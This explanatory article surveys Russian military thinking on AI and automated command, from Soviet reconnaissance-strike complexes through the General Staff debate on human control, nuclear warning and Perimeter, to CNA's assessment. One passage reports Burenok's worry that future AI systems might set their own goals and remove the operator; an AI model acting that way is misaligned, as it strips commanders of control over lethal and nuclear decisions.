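# Russian military thinking on AI, automated command and decision speed

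## Soviet origins, the post-2008 reforms and Putin's 2017 remark

Russian officers have argued since the last decades of the Soviet Union that the side that finds targets, decides and strikes faster will win, and that computers are the way to gain that speed. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the latest addition to that argument. Outside Russia, the best-known statement on the subject is President Vladimir Putin's remark of 1 September 2017 that whoever takes the lead in AI "will become the ruler of the world".

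### Putin's remark and its setting

Putin made his 2017 remark about AI to schoolchildren, at a televised "open lesson" in Yaroslavl, a city north-east of Moscow, on 1 September, the first day of the Russian school year. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) gives his opening remarks and puts the expected online audience at more than a million pupils. The pupils watched videos about nuclear icebreakers, a space launch centre and telemedicine, and Putin urged them to choose a profession early and to outdo Russia's competitors. The opening remarks do not mention AI or the armed forces, but AI came up later in the event.

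The rest of Putin's remarks on AI were more cautious than the famous sentence. The Associated Press, in *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler...'* (2017), quoted him as saying that AI brings "colossal opportunities and threats that are difficult to predict now" and that a monopoly would be "strongly undesirable". He said Russia would share its know-how with other countries, as it already did with nuclear technology, according to the fuller wording on the news site GantNews. Putin also predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a side whose drones lost to the enemy's would have to surrender.

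Some outlets took the remark as a Russian plan to dominate the world through AI. Meyer (2017) corrected them three days later in the Fortune article *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, pointing to the passage on monopoly. *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, on the defence site The War Zone, noted that Putin had not been speaking specifically about military uses, although the drone forecast was plainly about war. Writers kept quoting the sentence nonetheless. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, opens with it and presents it as the moment when AI reached the forefront of international politics.

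Putin's remark, made in a lesson to schoolchildren, is evidence that by 2017 he saw AI as a matter of national power. Alexander Baunov, a Carnegie analyst whom Sherwin (2017) interviewed for *Putin lectures Russian schoolchildren*, considered the lesson part of the campaign for the March 2018 presidential election. Russia's military doctrine is a separate, formal document that the president approves, and the version then in force dated from December 2014. Putin gave the armed forces no task in the lesson, and in the reported passages he did not discuss how commanders should decide or how quickly.

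The military case for AI has to be found in other sources. Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues studied official statements and professional journals for *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2021), a report from CNA, a research organisation with ties to the US Navy. They concluded that economic modernisation best explains Russia's overall AI goals, while the armed forces stress autonomy and managing information for decisions. The military's interest in managing information for decisions long predates 2017.

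### The target that moves

Command and control (C2) is the people, procedures and equipment that commanders use to learn about the situation, make decisions and direct forces. The decision cycle is the time from detecting something to acting on it, including the time spent assessing it, deciding what to do and giving orders.

Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft spots a tank company resting in a wood, and the company will move on in fifteen minutes. The crew reports the position. A staff officer checks it against the map, a commander decides to attack and picks an artillery battery, a signaller sends the order, and the gunners work out their settings and fire. If each of these five steps takes five minutes, the shells land on an empty wood ten minutes after the tanks have left. At two minutes a step, they land with five minutes to spare. The strike can succeed only if

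report + assessment + decision + order + firing < time the target stays put.

Adding guns does not help a force that takes too long to act. Its commander can shorten that time or lengthen the enemy's, since the enemy faces the same problem. Russian writers call the second course the disorganisation of enemy control, which means slowing or breaking the opponent's command by electronic warfare, cyber attack or strikes.

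The Russian military uses automated control systems (ACS) to speed up decisions. These are networked computers that gather, process and pass on the information needed to command troops and weapons. Russian texts abbreviate the term as ASU, or ASUV for the control of troops, and some Western papers, including CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, write ACCS. The term dates from the Soviet era, although Defense One's *Russia Is Accelerating Its Own Link-Everything Network* (2021) introduced the ACS as an "AI-linked concept" that Russian leaders had advanced over several years.

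In *Recce-Strike Complexes in Soviet Theory and Practice* (1990), the US Army researcher Milan Vego relied on the Soviet military encyclopedia and its companion dictionaries to define terms such as ASUV. The Soviets described an ASUV as the process of developing computers and related equipment and introducing them into staff work to improve combat readiness and the efficiency of troop control. Its tasks include collecting and evaluating information, modelling combat mathematically, forecasting the situation and comparing possible decisions. People now call much of this decision support, which is software that forecasts or recommends while a human commander decides. A separate entry covers the automated control of weapons, which the Soviets described as a "man-machine system".

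Network-centric warfare, a later and wider idea, means fighting with sensors, commanders and weapons joined in one information network. The Russian military definition in the Jamestown Foundation's *Tracing Russia's Path to Network-Centric Military Capability* starts from information superiority. The network gives everyone in an operation a shared picture of the situation, which speeds up command and raises the pace of operations.

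### The Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex

From the mid-1970s, Soviet theorists predicted that precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerised command would bring a new revolution in military affairs, as Watts recounts in *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (2011). The best known of these theorists was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff until 1984. American projects added to Soviet concern, especially Assault Breaker, a plan to hit armoured formations far behind the front with guided weapons. According to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (2026), Soviet planners expected that if such weapons worked, units would scatter to avoid being hit, gaps would open between them, and battalions and regiments would do most of the fighting.

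A Soviet offensive in Europe could succeed only if it destroyed NATO's increasingly mobile nuclear launchers and command posts before NATO used them. The proposed solution was the reconnaissance-strike complex, which used automated control to link reconnaissance directly to long-range precision weapons. Vego lists four components: an automated reconnaissance and guidance system, a mobile ground control centre, the precision weapons, and a system for precisely locating the complex itself. Commanders would assemble these parts for a particular task rather than keep them as a standing unit. Grau and Bartles, in *The Russian Reconnaissance Fire Complex Comes of Age*, distinguish it from its tactical counterpart, the reconnaissance-fire complex, which did the same job at shorter range with artillery.

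Soviet forces had been reconnoitring a target twice, once before planning an action and again just before the strike, and armoured units used the interval to move. Putting sensor and weapon on one automated system saved time by making the second reconnaissance unnecessary. This also removed a chance to notice mistakes, so the first reconnaissance had to be right. The cycle from identifying a target to destroying it was to last no more than six to ten minutes, and in good conditions artillery fire might arrive within two minutes.

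Vego doubted that Soviet equipment could meet those required figures. Soviet authors wrote openly about American complexes but never directly about their own, so outsiders had to infer what existed. Makers of Soviet minicomputers guaranteed 200 hours of error-free work, against a world standard of 20,000 to 40,000, and early machines exchanged data by punch card and magnetic tape. Command was highly centralised, and Vego expected resistance to smaller, dispersed computers because they would give their users more independence. *Cold War Computer Arms Race* reports that Marshal Ogarkov told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that modern military power rested on computers, and that the Soviet Defence Ministry did not have a computer in every office.

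The concept survived the collapse of the Soviet Union. The most useful record of it is Thomas's *Russian Electronic, Information, Navigation, and Reconnaissance-Strike and -Fire Operations* (2020), which traces it through Russian military journals from 1984 onward. In 1996, 21 years before Putin's remark, Colonel General Viktor Barynkin, head of the General Staff's Main Operations Directorate, forecast that command systems with elements of AI would handle planning and fire control in the twenty-first century. In 2005 a Colonel Matveyev wrote of future systems that would attack three to seven minutes after detection, with a fifty per cent chance of destroying the target.

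Major General Vadim Marusin of the Ground Forces, quoted by Grau and Bartles, later went much further, saying that the cycle from reconnaissance to engagement "takes literally 10 seconds". An artillery shell can take longer than that to reach a distant target, so the figure can at best describe the time needed to pass data from observer to gun.

### What Russian officers took from American wars

The United States built much of what Soviet theorists had described, and Russian officers studied the results closely. After the Gulf War of 1991, General Vladimir Slipchenko wrote of a "sixth generation" of warfare, fought at a distance with precision weapons and information systems, and warned that ignoring it would badly harm Russia. Russian analysts also took up US Air Force colonel John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), in which the aim is to complete the cycle faster than the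 opponent.

Colonel Aleksandr Kondratyev, a specialist in military intelligence, interpreted the loop in the way that mattered most for automation. The historian Jacob Kipp summarised his argument for the Jamestown Foundation study. Industrial war had emphasised the second half of the loop, deciding and acting with troops and firepower. In the information age, the emphasis moved to the first half, observing and orienting, where networks and computing power had brought the largest gains. On this view, an army becomes faster mainly by learning sooner what is happening. Kondratyev still warned that networks would not solve every problem, since they make the whole system of fighting more complex, which brings new dangers.

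The 2003 invasion of Iraq was the favourite example. General Nikolai Makarov, then chief of the General Staff, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta in March 2010 that Russian planning norms called for two or three times the enemy's strength to break its forces and five or six times to be sure of defeating them. By his count, the Iraqis had outnumbered the Americans five or six to one and lost within three weeks. He offered this as confirmation of the network-centric method. It is weak proof, because US forces also controlled the air, and a lost war and twelve years of sanctions had worn down the Iraqi army.

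Other Russian military writers focused on disrupting the enemy's command. The tactician I. N. Vorobyev argued in 2007, in the General Staff's journal Military Thought (Voennaya Mysl), that electronic attack on command was becoming as effective a weapon as firepower. S. G. Chekinov and S. A. Bogdanov, two retired officers, wrote in 2013 that American planners expected an enemy to stop resisting after losing up to half of its control system's capacity. In 2017 four specialists estimated in Military Thought that large Russian formations would need two and a half to three times their existing electronic warfare capacity to disorganise an enemy's command by jamming alone, without also destroying equipment by fire.

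General Makhmut Gareev, the most respected of the traditionalists, argued against adopting the American model of network-centric warfare at all, and other critics thought it alien to Russian military culture. A collection of materials that the General Staff issued in 2010 described units organising themselves without waiting for orders, which is one of the main ways a networked force saves time. The cultural objection had merit, because Russian commanders delegated little and the army lacked the professional sergeants who make such decisions in Western armies.

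### The Georgia war and the reforms

When Russia won its five-day war with Georgia in August 2008, its army still relied largely on paper for command. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Revolution in Russian Military Decision-Making* reports that in the early 2000s the armed forces could not pass digital communications down their command structure. McDermott (2021), in *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War*, writes that Russian forces had also long struggled to locate and fix targets and to follow up with precision strikes. Reports of a target came late or not at all, and those that arrived then went through a chain of offices.

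The government had planned a reform for years and authorised it after the 2008 war with Georgia. Until then, the case for faster decisions had rested on theory and other countries' campaigns, and the war added Russia's own experience. *The Russian Military Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control* (McDermott and Bartles, 2020) describes digital command as a core element of the reform, known as the "New Look".

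The quickest gain in command speed came from reorganisation, which needed no new computers. By the end of 2010 the Defence Ministry had merged its military districts into four. In wartime each became a joint strategic command, with the other services' forces in its area under one commander. This reduced the stages an order passed through from 16 to 5. If every stage took ten minutes, that change alone would cut the total time from two hours and forty minutes to fifty minutes. In December 2014 the ministry added the National Defence Management Centre (NDMC), the central command post in Moscow, to connect the leadership of the defence and security services in real time.

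Automation went more slowly. The General Staff tried out a new automated system in three exercises in 2009, and Makarov hoped to settle the main questions of network-centric capability within two to three years. The software would propose options, choose weapons and estimate the effect of an attack, but "the commanding officer still has the final say". After the Kavkaz 2012 exercise, near the end of Makarov's tenure, the General Staff recommended cancelling the contract for automated command and control, and only political intervention saved it. The tactical level proved hardest. Work on a digital system for it, including ESU TZ, the main pre-war attempt, took almost two decades. Russian reports from Kavkaz 2016 were much more positive, though an exercise does not test a network against an enemy trying to break it.

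In October 2010 Vitaly Shlykov, whom the Jamestown study calls the intellectual father of the reform, said that senior officers and politicians had no advanced grasp of network-centric warfare but understood enough to use it to "light a fire under" the defence industry. The slogan served to win budgets as well as to guide planning, which is a reason to be cautious about official enthusiasm for it.

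By 2017 the professional case for speed had grown stronger. That year, in Military Thought, Chekinov and Bogdanov named speed, synchronisation and concurrency as the decisive factors in future operations, and wrote that information technologies working in nanoseconds would set the tempo of war. Their article is a far better guide to military thinking than Putin's remark in Yaroslavl, though it too was a forecast, written by two retired officers. It also leaves out the fact that most of the time in the decision cycle is spent by people checking reports, agreeing on what they mean and taking responsibility for orders. A faster processor saves time there only if commanders are willing to let it do part of that work.

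## The General Staff debate on speed, AI and human control, 2018–2021

Between 2018 and 2021, Russian officers and defence researchers debated in their professional journals how much of a commander's work a computer could take over. Nearly all wanted faster decisions, but they disagreed about whether machines would one day make them. They wrote much less about which decisions a human should keep.

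### The argument for speed

The argument starts with the volume of data, because networked sensors, satellites and cyberspace produce more information than a staff can read. As Edmonds and colleagues summarise the Russian view, an army that cannot collect, analyse and pass on this information quickly cannot expect to win. *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), researcher Oleg Shakirov's survey of Russian military journals for the European Leadership Network, quotes some writers who add that the data are varied and often contradictory. This is a harder problem than volume, because a faster computer does not settle which of two conflicting reports is true.

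Delay also lets mobile targets escape, as earlier writers on reconnaissance-strike complexes had recognised. Processing therefore has to be automatic, because a staff cannot simply work harder. A motorised rifle brigade's operations section has five people, and McDermott and Bartles cite a Russian estimate that routine staff work at that level takes 200 man-hours a week, or forty hours each. At that rate someone has to enter 600 to 800 map symbols and notes an hour, and people enter fewer when they are tired.

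Command speed matters relative to the enemy's. Russian planners estimated that the most advanced foreign armies needed eight hours to produce a battle plan, and they wanted to produce one for a similar force in under six. They could also increase their lead by disorganising the enemy's control. That idea began in writing on electronic warfare and spread to other kinds of attack, including attacks that use AI and automation to change the situation faster than the enemy's command can follow. If jamming and strikes on command posts lengthened the enemy's planning time from eight hours to twelve, a Russian lead of two hours would grow to six, even without better Russian software.

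The enemy can do the same, and McDermott and Bartles thought it would hurt Russian commanders more than NATO ones. A NATO commander starts planning as information comes in. Russian commanders tend to wait until they are confident they have all of it, and some would have no training in starting to plan with less. Russia did not appear to rehearse the problem in its large exercises.

### How a Russian commander decides

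A Russian commander devises the plan himself, whereas a US Army commander chooses from several courses of action that the staff drafts after studying the situation. The Russian commander picks from well-rehearsed battle drills set out in the Combat Regulations of the Ground Forces, and often draws the resulting plan on a map. He decides which enemy forces to destroy, with what and in what order, gives each unit its task, and sets the lines and times at which the units coordinate. His staff, smaller than a Western one, then checks that the plan will work and turns it into detailed orders.

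Much of the checking is arithmetic. Officers calculate how long a column will take to pass a point, how many shells will destroy a given share of a target, and how many lorry trips a load needs. They used to do this with nomograms, printed charts on which a straight line drawn across several scales gives the answer. The armed forces have since computerised these calculations. Planning a brigade's supply and maintenance support once took up to a day and now takes about three hours.

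The most important calculation is the correlation of forces and means. It compares the two sides' combat power, adjusted for equipment, training, terrain, morale and what each side is doing, and gives a probability of success and an expected rate of advance. McDermott and Bartles concluded that automation would help the Russian army more than NATO armies, because Russian planning relies more on formulas and less on estimates that staff officers write themselves.

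Choosing the plan is much harder to calculate. McDermott and Bartles reprint a 2012 post by a Russian military blogger, dragon_first_ru, who tried to write the whole process as an algorithm. In his example, a battalion has orders to seize a hill. The computer scores each option, such as a night attack or a sweep round the flank, on criteria like time, ammunition and losses, and adds up the scores. The option with the highest total scores zero on losses, so the battalion would take the hill but be unfit to fight afterwards. The commander has to change the plan, and the program has to recalculate everything. Each option has about forty parameters. A brigade commander and staff working without automation have thirty-five minutes for this stage.

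The blogger's main objection was that nobody had reliable numbers to put into such a program. He wrote that military science had no figures for how much attacking a flank with two platoons instead of one raises the chance of success, or for the effects of fatigue, surprise and how well units work together, which often decide small battles. Higher headquarters already had programs of this kind, and in exercises these had produced cautious plans that an enemy could easily predict.

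He was answering senior officers, including Colonel General Vladimir Chirkin, the commander of the Ground Forces, who had called that June for software to give tactical commanders "intellectual support". The blogger wanted software that delivered the commander's own orders faster, shared fresh information and identified the targets whose loss would disorganise the enemy's control. His objection about missing numbers reappeared in another form when AI became a topic in the journals.

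### Replacing the commander or helping him

In one of the more hopeful articles, published in *Military Thought* in 2020, O. V. Maslenikov and his co-authors called "intellectualisation" an important part of digitising the armed forces. Russian writers use "digitisation" to mean the spread of information technology through the military. Edmonds and colleagues quote a journal definition of intellectualisation as the wide use of AI for creative functions that people have traditionally kept for themselves. Maslenikov and his co-authors presented AI as helping officers rather than replacing them, and wrote that it gives military professionals "predictive power beyond the reach of humans". They also tied operational superiority to a single network that joins every level of command, down to the individual serviceman.

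Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, head of the General Staff's Military Academy, went further in the same journal in January 2021. Judging from current trends, he believed that military robots would inevitably move from human control towards greater autonomy, and that Russia had to plan for it. He wanted self-learning systems that could analyse large volumes of data for weapons management, strategic forecasting and decision-making. Fink (2021), in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*, quotes him as expecting AI to help create new ways of using the armed forces, up to a "global military campaign". Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, cite his article among the sources for a claim that AI might make weapon systems five to fifteen times more effective.

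Edmonds and colleagues thought that Russians saw autonomous weapons as inevitable largely because of how they read American and Chinese intentions. In this view, Russia must prepare for such weapons because its rivals will build them. That may be a good reason to prepare, but it is not evidence that a machine can command troops well.

Colonels D. V. Galkin, P. A. Polyandra and A. V. Stepanov described how autonomy might develop, also in *Military Thought* in January 2021. (Puranen and Kukkola spell the second name Koliandra.) They argued that military AI was narrow and that the systems had no common environment in which to work together. If a country built one, the systems could find targets, match them to weapons and make decisions among themselves. Edmonds and colleagues note that this line of thinking usually ends in speculation about replacing people altogether at the tactical level and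 just above it.

Russia was far from meeting that condition. The Russian specialists A. Ya. Oleynikov and I. I. Chusov had written in 2017 that NATO set out its interoperability standards in one document and that the Russian armed forces had no equivalent. They warned that Russia could lose command and control in a network-centric war. They also expected an enemy to aim cyber attacks at the interfaces where systems connect, which would make the common environment a target. In another 2021 article, Galkin, Stepanov and others thought that autonomous combat robots would take ten to fifteen years to develop.

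The best-known doubter was Vasily Burenok, a reserve major general, president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences and former head of a Defence Ministry research institute on weapons development. In 2018 he wrote an article on the future of military AI with R. A. Durnev and K. U. Kryukov for the journal Armament and Economics. They saw a use for AI in analysing intelligence and in helping commanders decide as a situation changed. They did not think it could replace a commander's judgement, because it lacked the training data to produce ingenious or risky solutions. A program can learn to recognise tanks from thousands of photographs, but there are too few well-documented brilliant attacks to train it in the same way. They also worried that future systems might set their own goals and remove the operator altogether.

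Burenok returned to the subject in *Military Thought* in April 2021, in an article that Fink reviewed in detail. Burenok complained that Russian writers were calling almost any programmed device AI. By his definition, an automated system follows prewritten rules, while AI can make decisions from incomplete information in situations those rules do not cover, and can teach itself to do better. The confusion matters because an army that mistakes automation for AI may stop trying to build AI. Two years later, the European Leadership Network study still found that a lack of shared terms complicated discussion both within and between countries.

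Burenok thought algorithms were easier to write for a weapon than for commanding troops, because a weapon has a limited task. In combat "similar situations do not repeat themselves", so no set of algorithms can cover every case a commander will meet. He concluded that, for the time being, automation in command could only prepare information for the commander's decision. This argument is strong against fixed rules but weaker against a system that learns, which does not need to have met the same situation before. Burenok himself defined AI by that ability, so his scepticism applies mainly to the software of 2021.

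He also set out five unsolved problems, for Russia and everyone else:

- gathering and structuring knowledge about political and military threats;
- modelling how people reason from mixed information during combat;
- letting people and machines talk in ordinary language, including informal orders given when lives are at risk;
- planning and controlling combat from many different sources that keep changing;
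- training systems while they are in use, so that they build up skill.

Large language models have since solved much of the third problem, though an informal order under fire is harder to handle than an office conversation. The other four bear more directly on whether a machine could command. Doubt that it could persisted in Russian journals. Buravlev and Vetoshkin (2024) argued in *Искусственный интеллект* ("Artificial Intelligence") that AI cannot replace human intelligence, because human intelligence has a moral side as well as an ability to learn.

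### Where human control should end

At the AI Journey conference on 4 December 2020, Putin said that AI would never replace people. He said that machines would control people to a considerable extent, as many modern devices already do, but that people must ultimately control the machines. *Человек должен контролировать машины* ("A human must control the machines"), published in the Russian periodical ССТ in 2022, reproduces extracts from the transcript. Edmonds and colleagues report that Putin also described AI systems as "faithful assistants", while expecting AI-enhanced weapons to shape the outcome of future combat.

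The word "ultimately" is vague. An officer who approves every shot could claim to be in ultimate control, but so could one who can only cancel an attack, or one who switches the system on in the morning and leaves it running. Yuri Borisov, a deputy defence minister until 2018, gave a simpler reason for confidence, which was that new technologies will not work without people because people create them. That does not follow, since people also make landmines, which work with nobody there.

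Edmonds and colleagues looked for a line in Russian military writing between what machines and people should decide, but found no clear one. The Defence Ministry already seemed to be planning for robots that could act on their own. Two articles come closest to drawing a line. Galkin and his co-authors draw it by level of war. They foresee machines making decisions in tactical fighting, but want people to make the final decision on nuclear weapons. Burenok draws it by type of task, and considers weapons easier to automate than the command of troops. Because he bases this division on technical difficulty, it would shift as software improved.

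An officer could not apply either division without also knowing which targets a machine may attack without approval, how long a human has to object, and who answers for a mistake. Burenok ended his April article by warning that people who let a system plan its own behaviour and rewrite its own algorithms are taking "a very risky path". In *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs*, published the same year, Burenok (2021) described eight problems in making such systems comply with international humanitarian law.

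The demand for speed makes a line harder to hold. Once computers have shortened everything else, the human decision is what takes the time.

### The missile-unit model

In 2015 the Peter the Great Military Academy, which trains officers for Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, proposed a mathematical model of automated logistics for units that operate mobile intercontinental missiles. The model was meant to make information processing 2.8 times faster, decision-making 1.3 times faster and the whole management cycle 1.9 times faster. These figures come second-hand from notes on Shakirov's study on Knowt, a website for sharing study notes, and they describe the proposal's goals rather than results from missile units.

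The arithmetic is still instructive. Suppose the cycle consists only of processing and deciding, and takes 100 minutes. The three figures then fit together only if processing took about 59 minutes and deciding about 41:

before: 59 + 41 = 100 minutes

after: 59 ÷ 2.8 + 41 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 21.1 + 31.5 = 52.6 minutes

100 ÷ 52.6 ≈ 1.9

Decision-making used to take 41 per cent of the cycle and now takes 60 per cent, or 31.5 minutes. Those minutes would remain even if a computer processed everything instantly, so faster processing alone could never make the cycle more than about 3.2 times faster than it was at the start, a limit known in computer science as Amdahl's law. Doubling the processing speed again would save about ten and a half minutes. Making decisions twice as fast as they originally were, instead of 1.3 times, would save eleven minutes.

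A real cycle has other stages, such as sending orders, which would change how the 100 minutes are divided. The stage that speeds up least would still limit how fast the whole cycle could run. In this model that stage is the decision, so each improvement in the software strengthens the case for automating the decision too.

### Nuclear warning and Perimeter

That case ought to be strongest in nuclear warning, where leaders may have only minutes. Russian military analysts fear an American first strike with precision weapons, cyber attacks and space-based systems. If such a strike destroyed enough of Russia's arsenal, American missile defences might stop much of the rest. Edmonds and colleagues argue that this fear helps explain Russia's apparent posture of launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after detecting an attack but before the attack can destroy them.

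Russian writers therefore want faster analysis. Galkin and his co-authors called for AI in decision support, to protect Russia against an American "global strike" and to follow political and military developments as they change. Reports in February 2021 described a plan to add AI to the radar stations that warn of missile attack, to help them measure and assess threats better, though no part of the system was to "think" on its own. Stefanovich, an arms researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, lists logistics, missile-attack warning and the control of nuclear weapons among the areas where Russia uses such technologies or plans to.

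After reviewing an American debate that included Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin's 2019 article "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'", Galkin and his co-authors concluded that people should decide whether to launch. They did not mention that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had publicly rejected the article's reasoning in September 2019. The omission made American opinion look more favourable to automation than it was.

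Officers who run the nuclear forces describe their present systems in similar terms. In one case that Shakirov quotes, which the Knowt notes date to March 2022, radars and command posts detected a missile launch, and personnel then analysed the missile's flight to judge whether the launch was genuine. According to the same notes, Colonel General Sergei Karakayev, commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, calls the system for delivering combat orders automated but not automatic, meaning that it still needs a person to act. How much that person adds depends on the time available, and an officer with only two minutes may do little more than accept the computer's output.

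Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", is a Soviet command system that analysts believe Russia still uses. The authorities switch it on in a crisis, and its sensors look for signs of a nuclear attack. If an attack has incapacitated the political leadership, the system can order Russia's remaining forces to retaliate. Edmonds and colleagues describe it as semi-automatic. A human command unit is thought to compare the sensor data with the authority the leadership gave the unit in advance.

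Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation and to reduce the pressure on leaders to decide quickly. Leaders who fear that a first strike will kill them have to decide on the first warning, even if it might be false. If they know that retaliation will follow anyway, they can wait for proof. Automation here gives people more time to decide, whereas the journals wanted it to speed up decisions on the battlefield. The protection depends on both the human unit and the sensors working during a nuclear attack, which nobody can fully test. According to the Knowt notes, Stefanovich thinks a fully automatic version is technically feasible, and that Russia could reconsider giving machines launch authority if relations between the nuclear powers deteriorated quickly.

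## How CNA and other Western analysts judged Russian progress, 2020–2022

Analysts outside Russia had to work out how much of what Russian officers wanted already existed. CNA made the fullest attempt in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, a May 2021 report by Edmonds and seven colleagues. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then responsible for bringing AI into the US armed forces, sponsored the report. The researchers concluded that Russia might not drive AI innovation but was giving priority to investing in AI and using it.

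### What CNA could see

The report grew out of more than twenty newsletters that CNA had published every two weeks. Edmonds and colleagues drew on Russian-language laws, official statements, product descriptions, conference papers and military journals. For information on the armed forces, they relied more on news reports, many from the newspaper Izvestia and the state agencies TASS and RIA Novosti. The newsletter continued on the same basis after the report came out, and CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2022) is its twenty-ninth issue.

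Edmonds and colleagues acknowledged the limits of this method. Many people who spoke and wrote about AI in Russia did not understand it well, so the team asked CNA's own AI specialists for help and did not present the result as a technical review. The team listed every military system that any report connected with AI or autonomy, even where the report mentioned only "AI components" without detail.

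One entry is the POM-3 landmine, whose maker claims that its seismic sensor can tell a soldier's footsteps from a farmer's. Edmonds and colleagues pointed out that sea mines had long recognised ships by their recorded signatures, so it was unclear what AI added. The list is a good guide to what the Russian press called AI, but it could overstate Russian progress because manufacturers had reasons to exaggerate, or understate it because secret programmes would not have appeared in the press.

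### Command automation from Moscow to the guns

The National Defence Management Centre (NDMC) in Moscow is at the top of Russia's military command system. Its mission covers the armed forces, regions of strategic interest abroad, and social and political conditions inside Russia. It houses the military's supercomputers and reportedly uses AI to organise information on units, nuclear forces and foreign events.

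In December 2019 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced a system for predicting wars. Staff would fill a database with details of past conflicts, such as how many ships, aircraft and missiles took part in the campaign against Yugoslavia and at what times of day. If similar forces gathered elsewhere, the system would act as an "alarm clock". Shoigu said it also recommended a response, based on earlier mistakes.

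Edmonds and colleagues compared the NDMC's system with KAIROS, a programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. KAIROS aimed to make computers recognise complex events from schemas, which are general outlines of how a type of event unfolds. Earlier systems had either failed to match schemas to real events or needed too much manual training. The CNA team found nothing like schemas in the reporting on the NDMC, and little on how the ministry coded old conflicts or how the system learned from them.

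Wars are also rare, which makes any such alarm unreliable. Suppose the system watches 1,000 military build-ups, of which ten lead to war. It spots nine of the ten and wrongly raises the alarm for only a tenth of the other 990:

correct alarms: 9

false alarms: 990 × 0.1 = 99

share of alarms that are correct: 9 ÷ 108 ≈ 8 per cent

Officers would still have to examine all 108 cases, so the system would direct their attention without making the decision any easier.

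One level down, the headquarters that direct armies and other large formations had Akatsiya-M, which gives commanders a current picture of the fighting. It was reportedly the basis for the ACS of the Russian armed forces, an umbrella name for many separate systems with different purposes. In 2021 the military was still installing Akatsiya-M in operational-level units.

The head of the ministry's information systems department had described the wider plan in 2019. It combined central cloud servers with "foggy" computing, in which smaller computers are placed closer to the users. With these nearby computers, a headquarters can keep working when the enemy cuts its link to the central servers. The plan also included software for searching large amounts of unsorted data and for sharing databases among users with different access rights.

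Edmonds and colleagues reproduced a Russian army journal's diagram of a reconnaissance-strike complex, which links reconnaissance to artillery. They wrote that the ground forces both envisaged the complex and were deploying it, but gave no number of units. In April 2021 the Defence Ministry announced that troops in Syria had tested Strelets-M, a wearable reconnaissance and communications set, by using it to direct Orion strike drones to targets.

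### The Caspian and Crimean drills

Edmonds and colleagues cited two exercises from 2019 as examples of the ACS at work. In one, a Caspian drill, air, land and naval forces shared one information network. As soon as a sensor detected a target, data on it entered the system, and the command chose a method of attack to suit the target. Press reports credited the system with "AI elements" but did not explain what these did.

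The Crimean drill in June 2019 simulated a surprise attack by 70 cruise missiles. An ACS linked S-400 long-range and Pantsir-S short-range air defence systems with radar units, aircraft and Black Sea forces. Officers in charge said the design drew on lessons from Syria.

Air defence is a task where automation plainly helps, because much of the work is matching launchers to targets. Suppose 70 crews each fire at one of the 70 missiles, chosen at random because they cannot see what the others are doing. Some missiles attract several shots, and on average about 26 attract none:

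70 × (69 ÷ 70)⁷⁰ ≈ 26

Real crews do better than this by dividing the sky into sectors, but a shared computer can assign every missile to somebody within seconds.

The drill was therefore a sensible test of linking different weapons, but weak evidence of how well the link would work in war. Defense One wrote that the defenders shot down dozens of missiles, "at least in state media accounts". The CNA report gives no count of interceptions, no reaction times and no comparison with crews working without the ACS. It states that human operators still ran the system. The ministry expected a later version to find targets and distribute missile strikes without operators.

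### How far the ACS resembled JADC2

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the US plan to link the sensors of all its armed services so that commanders can decide and act sooner. Edmonds and colleagues wrote that the Russian ACS "may be similar". They thought it would probably use cloud computing, like the American system, because the ministry was already moving to cloud technology.

Defense One went further, finding an "uncanny resemblance" to JADC2 and suggesting that Russia was copying the American move. Russian theorists did borrow from American writing on network-centric warfare, but Russia had been trying to build such a system for more than fifty years before JADC2. The Soviet government ordered an automated command system for front-line conventional forces in 1964, according to the Jamestown Foundation study, and the first elements of one, called Manevr, arrived only in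 the late 1980s.

Defense One also wrote that the ACS, unlike JADC2, might leave humans out of the loop. That claim rests on the ministry's hopes for a future version. That April, Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian unmanned systems who co-wrote the CNA report, described the Russian approach as a drive for more autonomy with a "human-in-the-loop".

The comparison between JADC2 and the ACS holds for their aims but is little guide to their performance, because JADC2 was still a concept in 2021 and the ACS was a collection of systems at different stages. Edmonds told Defense One that he saw the biggest improvements at the tactical and operational levels. The main difficulty was connecting the systems. In 2016 Major General I. A. Fedotov, a researcher at the General Staff Academy, had complained that the Russian command structure still consisted of separate chains for different kinds of forces.

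### People, companies and chips

State-owned companies led AI development in Russia, and much of the money came from the federal budget. Some Russians worried that this discouraged initiative and risk-taking. Edmonds and colleagues could not tell whether any private companies were joining the military effort. Specialists were scarce in commercial, industrial and defence work, partly because some left for well-paid jobs abroad. The government had started training programmes, but the CNA team expected the shortage to last for some time.

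In his April slides, *Russian Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research, Development, Test & Evaluation (RDT&E)*, Bendett (2021) grouped the NDMC, the ACS and the unified tactical system as Russia's work on command. The challenges he listed included home-grown expertise, replacing imported components, and cooperation with universities and industry. In August, he added in *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (Bendett, 2021) that state leaders were trying to adopt ways of working from the private sector.

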